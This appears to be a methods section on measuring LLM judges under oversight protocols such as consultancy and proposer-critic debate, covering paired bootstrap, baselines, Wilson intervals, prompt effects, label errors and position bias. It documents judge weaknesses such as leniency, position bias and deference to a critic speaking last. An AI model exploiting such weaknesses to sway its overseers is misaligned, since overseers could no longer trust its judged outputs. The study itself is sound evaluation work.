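Two protocols are easiest to compare when they differ only in what the judge reads. If the answers, the questions or the judge's instructions also differ, any of these could have changed the score.

### The same answers under every protocol

The simplest safeguard is to have a model write the answers once and reuse them under every protocol, as Elasky and colleagues did in nearly all of their runs. If each protocol instead got fresh answers to the 119 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, consultancy might get five more correct ones by chance. After consultancy, the Opus judge accepts 96% of correct answers but rejects only 30% of wrong ones, so those five extra correct answers alone would raise its accuracy by almost 3 points.

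Questions can also drop out of the comparison when models time out or return verdicts the software can't read. This may happen more often with long transcripts or hard problems. Elasky and colleagues excluded fewer than 5% of questions and compared protocols only on questions with valid results under every protocol.

Filling the gaps with a default verdict is riskier. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had two judges of different strength debate each other, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and didn't log how often this happened, so they don't attribute the gain to the debate. If software records "accept" for a random 13% of verdicts, TPR and FPR both move towards 100%, and J shrinks by 13%.

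Reusing answers also makes the comparison more precise. Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which has three steps:

1. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score under each protocol on the drawn questions, and take the difference.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

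In replies below their forum post, Elasky and colleagues report that the Opus judge's balanced accuracy was 13.1 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with an interval from 4.8 to 21.2. If the protocols had used separate puzzles instead of the same ones, the same results would have given an interval about 20 points wide rather than 16. Narrowing it to 16 would have taken about 50% more puzzles.

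Each resampling draw should keep all the verdicts on a question together. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and resampled the two verdicts together because they are not independent.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) classifies two judges as "separated" if the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero, at "parity" if the 90% interval stays within 5 points of zero, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Applied to macro-F1, this rule would put debate and consultancy at parity in the two pairings where debate didn't help. With a margin of 2 points, both comparisons would be inconclusive.

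### Baselines

A judge's score needs to be compared with what the judge could get without evaluating any answers. On the Opus pool, accepting every answer gives 60.5% accuracy and rejecting every answer gives 39.5%.

A third baseline accepts answers at random, at the same rate as the real judge. Elasky and colleagues calculated it for the larger Qwen pairing after a commenter suggested that macro-F1 might favor debate merely because the debate judge accepts fewer answers. The baseline scored 0.498 at debate's acceptance rate and 0.487 at consultancy's. That difference of about 1 point is too small to explain the measured gain of 14 points.

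A useful additional check for debate is how accurate a judge would be if it copied the critic. The accuracies below come from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues published.

| Debater and judge | Accept everything | Copy the critic | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 91% | 92% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 89% | 88% |
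| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 76% | 78% |

The judge never beats its critic by more than about 3 points, and in the larger Qwen pairing it does slightly worse. In their forum post, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly rubber-stamps a critic that classifies answers better. The judges' recall falls sharply when the critic is wrong, though critics also tend to be wrong on harder questions.

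### How many wrong answers?

Most pools contain fewer wrong answers than correct ones, so TNR is usually the less certain of the two rates. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Baygin and colleagues list for proportions, works well for small groups:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of answers of that kind, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. After consultancy, the Opus judge rejected 14 of 47 wrong answers, a TNR of 30% (95% interval: 19% to 44%). The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), can fail when a rate is near 0% or 100%. For the 71 of 72 correct answers accepted after debate, it gives an upper limit above 100%.

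Detecting a difference between two protocols takes many more wrong answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed under each protocol is about

separate answers: n ≈ 7.85 × [TNR₁(1 − TNR₁) + TNR₂(1 − TNR₂)] / d²

same answers: n ≈ 7.85 × (share of verdicts that change − d²) / d²

Detecting a difference between a TNR of 30% under one protocol and 40% under another takes about 350 wrong answers per protocol if each is tested on a separate set. If both are tested on the same set, it takes about 150 wrong answers when the judge's verdicts differ between protocols on 20% of them. The Opus judge's verdicts differed between answer-only judging and consultancy on 30–43% of wrong answers, which raises the number needed to between 230 and 330. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, collecting that many wrong answers would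 take roughly 580 to 830 puzzles, and the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has only 120.

Running the judge repeatedly on the same answers is a poor substitute. When Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge, the verdicts' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark, which means five verdicts carry about as much information as one.

Researchers can instead add more wrong answers to the pool. The table shows how the scores of the example judge from the first section (TPR 90%, TNR 70%) change when a set of 1,000 answers goes from 90% correct to 50% correct.

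| | 90% correct | 50% correct |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and TNR | 90% and 70% | 90% and 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Precision of acceptances | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| MCC | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Margin of error for TNR | ±9 points | ±4 points |

The TNR becomes more precise, but accuracy, precision, macro-F1, kappa and MCC describe an artificial pool. The Brier score and ECE also change. Researchers can calculate accuracy for the original pool by putting the measured TPR and TNR into the accuracy formula with that pool's share of correct answers.

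Adding wrong answers works only if they resemble the existing ones. Mistakes by a weaker model, for example, may be easier to spot. Duplicating existing answers narrows the interval without adding information. Collot and colleagues warn that adding examples can introduce an artificial shift, while discarding examples from the larger class wastes expensive labels.

### The judge's prompt and strength

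A protocol can look good because the judge's instructions hurt the protocol it is compared with. The main prompt in the Qwen programming experiments told the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defense as biased, reject a program only with a concrete failing input, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed all four instructions and also tried a larger judge. The table shows macro-F1 on the same transcripts.

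| Judge | Prompt | Answer-only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points |

With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt cut debate's advantage almost in half, mainly because the consultancy score rose by 8 points. The larger judge had a similar effect. With both changes, debate's advantage fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The score after debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, so the size of the advantage depended mostly on how well the judge did without a critic.

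Elasky and colleagues think the original prompt encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked. The judge rejected it, claiming that it would write to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last item. The line before the write checks for this case.

The simpler prompt isn't better for every judge. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 by 2 to 7 points under all four formats. Part of the loss may come from formatting, since the share of readable verdicts after debate fell from over 99% to 87%. Even neutral rewording can change verdicts. When Bellibatlu and colleagues replaced "Is this statement factually correct?" with phrasings such as "Is the following statement accurate?", judges agreed with their earlier verdicts 5.7 points less often, on average, than when they saw the same prompt twice. A comparison of protocols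 should therefore use at least two reasonable prompts and report the gain under each.

A judge's answer-only error rates on the task are a better guide to its strength than its size is, because larger judges aren't always stronger. Yang and colleagues found that going from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy from 46% to 68% on one benchmark but left it at about 77% on another.

Claims about judges in general also need models from several developers. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges, seven of them from one company. When they grouped judges by developer, the effect of rewording passed their threshold on only two of the four tasks. It would have passed on all four if they had treated every judge as independent. In the debate experiments, the critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

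### Wrong labels

Sometimes the judge is right and the label is wrong. If m is the fraction of answers labeled wrong that are in fact correct, and the judge treats these like other correct answers, then

measured FPR = (1 − m) × FPR + m × TPR

With a TPR of 95%, a true FPR of 30% and an m of 20%, the measured FPR is 43%.

In BigCodeBench, the set of Python tasks with many faulty tests, one test expects three files with the same name in the same folder, which no file system allows. Elasky and colleagues blame such faults for the judge's false positive rate of 90% after debate, compared with 30% in answer-only judging. They argue that bad labels hurt debate most because the debaters can truthfully defend a program that fits the specification but fails the test.

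But labels may not explain the whole gap. When Elasky and Nakasako first reported these figures in February 2026, they said the figures came from an already cleaned version of the benchmark, and they blamed credulous judges. In those debates, two participants each defended their own program, and when both programs were wrong, the judge often seemed to assume that one had to be right.

The formula also casts doubt on the idea that bad labels explain the gap. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers when it sees no argument. Since its measured FPR is 30%, at most a third of the answers labeled wrong could really be correct. Even if the judge accepted all of those after debate, it would also have to accept about 85% of the answers that really were wrong for its measured FPR to reach 90%. Bad labels could explain more of the gap if the judge rejected most of the mislabeled answers until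 the debaters defended them.

Elasky and Nakasako report that repairing the benchmark raised verdict accuracy by 20 to 25 points, so the labels clearly mattered. Researchers should recheck either all the labels or a random sample, without knowing the judge's verdicts under each protocol. If they recheck only the labels that conflict with the judge's verdicts after debate, every correction will favor debate.

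### Pairwise benchmarks and position bias

Many benchmarks avoid the problem of uneven pools by asking the judge to choose the better of two answers. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, the labels are evenly split, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. This is why Collot and colleagues consider accuracy suitable for pairwise judging.

In this setting, a preference for one position acts like leniency. Suppose a judge chooses the first answer 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. Its accuracy is 75% if the order is random, but 90% if the better answer always comes first and 60% if it always comes second. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* partly because it always put the correct answer first, so a judge that always chose "A" looked perfect.

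Randomizing the order of each pair prevents position bias from inflating accuracy, but the bias still causes errors. If a judge's choice changes when a pair is reversed, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts, so its average accuracy over both orders can't exceed about 93%. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32%, which limits its accuracy to 84%. Among the eight judges tested, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often.

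Position bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% of pairs on MT-Bench and 38% on the harder JudgeBench. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured 78.7% on one set of long texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight position bias on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly preferred the second of two summaries.

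A judge with a high rate of changed verdicts can still be useful. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) shows that most changes occur when two answers are close in quality, where mistakes have little effect on an overall ranking. Researchers should therefore report the rate of changed verdicts separately for close and clear-cut pairs.

Norman and colleagues note that the main judge benchmarks still give raw agreement as their headline figure. Some newer studies report more. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that judges chose the first position in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second position 4.2% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* adds kappa and a measure of how far the judge's rate of positive verdicts is from the rate in the labels. Norman and colleagues' recommended minimum checks include kappa, both orders, repeated runs and at least two benchmarks,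 but not separate error rates for correct and wrong answers, which matter most when a judge rules on one answer at a time.

In proposer-critic debate, researchers can't simply swap the two roles, but they can change the order in which the judge reads the speeches. Elasky and colleagues always put the critic's speech after the proposer's from the same round, so some of the critic's influence could come from speaking last.

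### An example of a minimal report

This report covers the Opus pairing. Its purpose is to choose a protocol for comparing models whose shares of correct answers may differ, so it uses balanced accuracy as the summary score.

Opus 4.6 answered 119 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, and Opus 4.5 judged the same answers under each protocol. An answer counts as correct if it matches the hidden grid exactly, and 72 of the 119 (60.5%) did. Brackets show 95% Wilson intervals.

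| | Answer-only judging | Open consultancy | Proposer-critic debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 47 | 69 | 71 |
| Correct answers rejected | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 19 | 33 | 22 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 28 | 14 | 25 |
| Acceptance rate | 55% | 86% | 78% |
| TPR | 65% (54–75%) | 96% (88–99%) | 99% (93–100%) |
| TNR | 60% (45–72%) | 30% (19–44%) | 53% (39–67%) |
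| Balanced accuracy | 62.4% | 62.8% | 75.9% |

Balanced accuracy is 13.1 points higher after debate than after consultancy (95% interval 4.8 to 21.2, paired bootstrap over puzzles). The difference of 0.4 points between consultancy and answer-only judging is too small to detect with this many puzzles. Always accepting or always rejecting would score 50%, and copying the critic would score 73.1%. All results come from one judge and one prompt.
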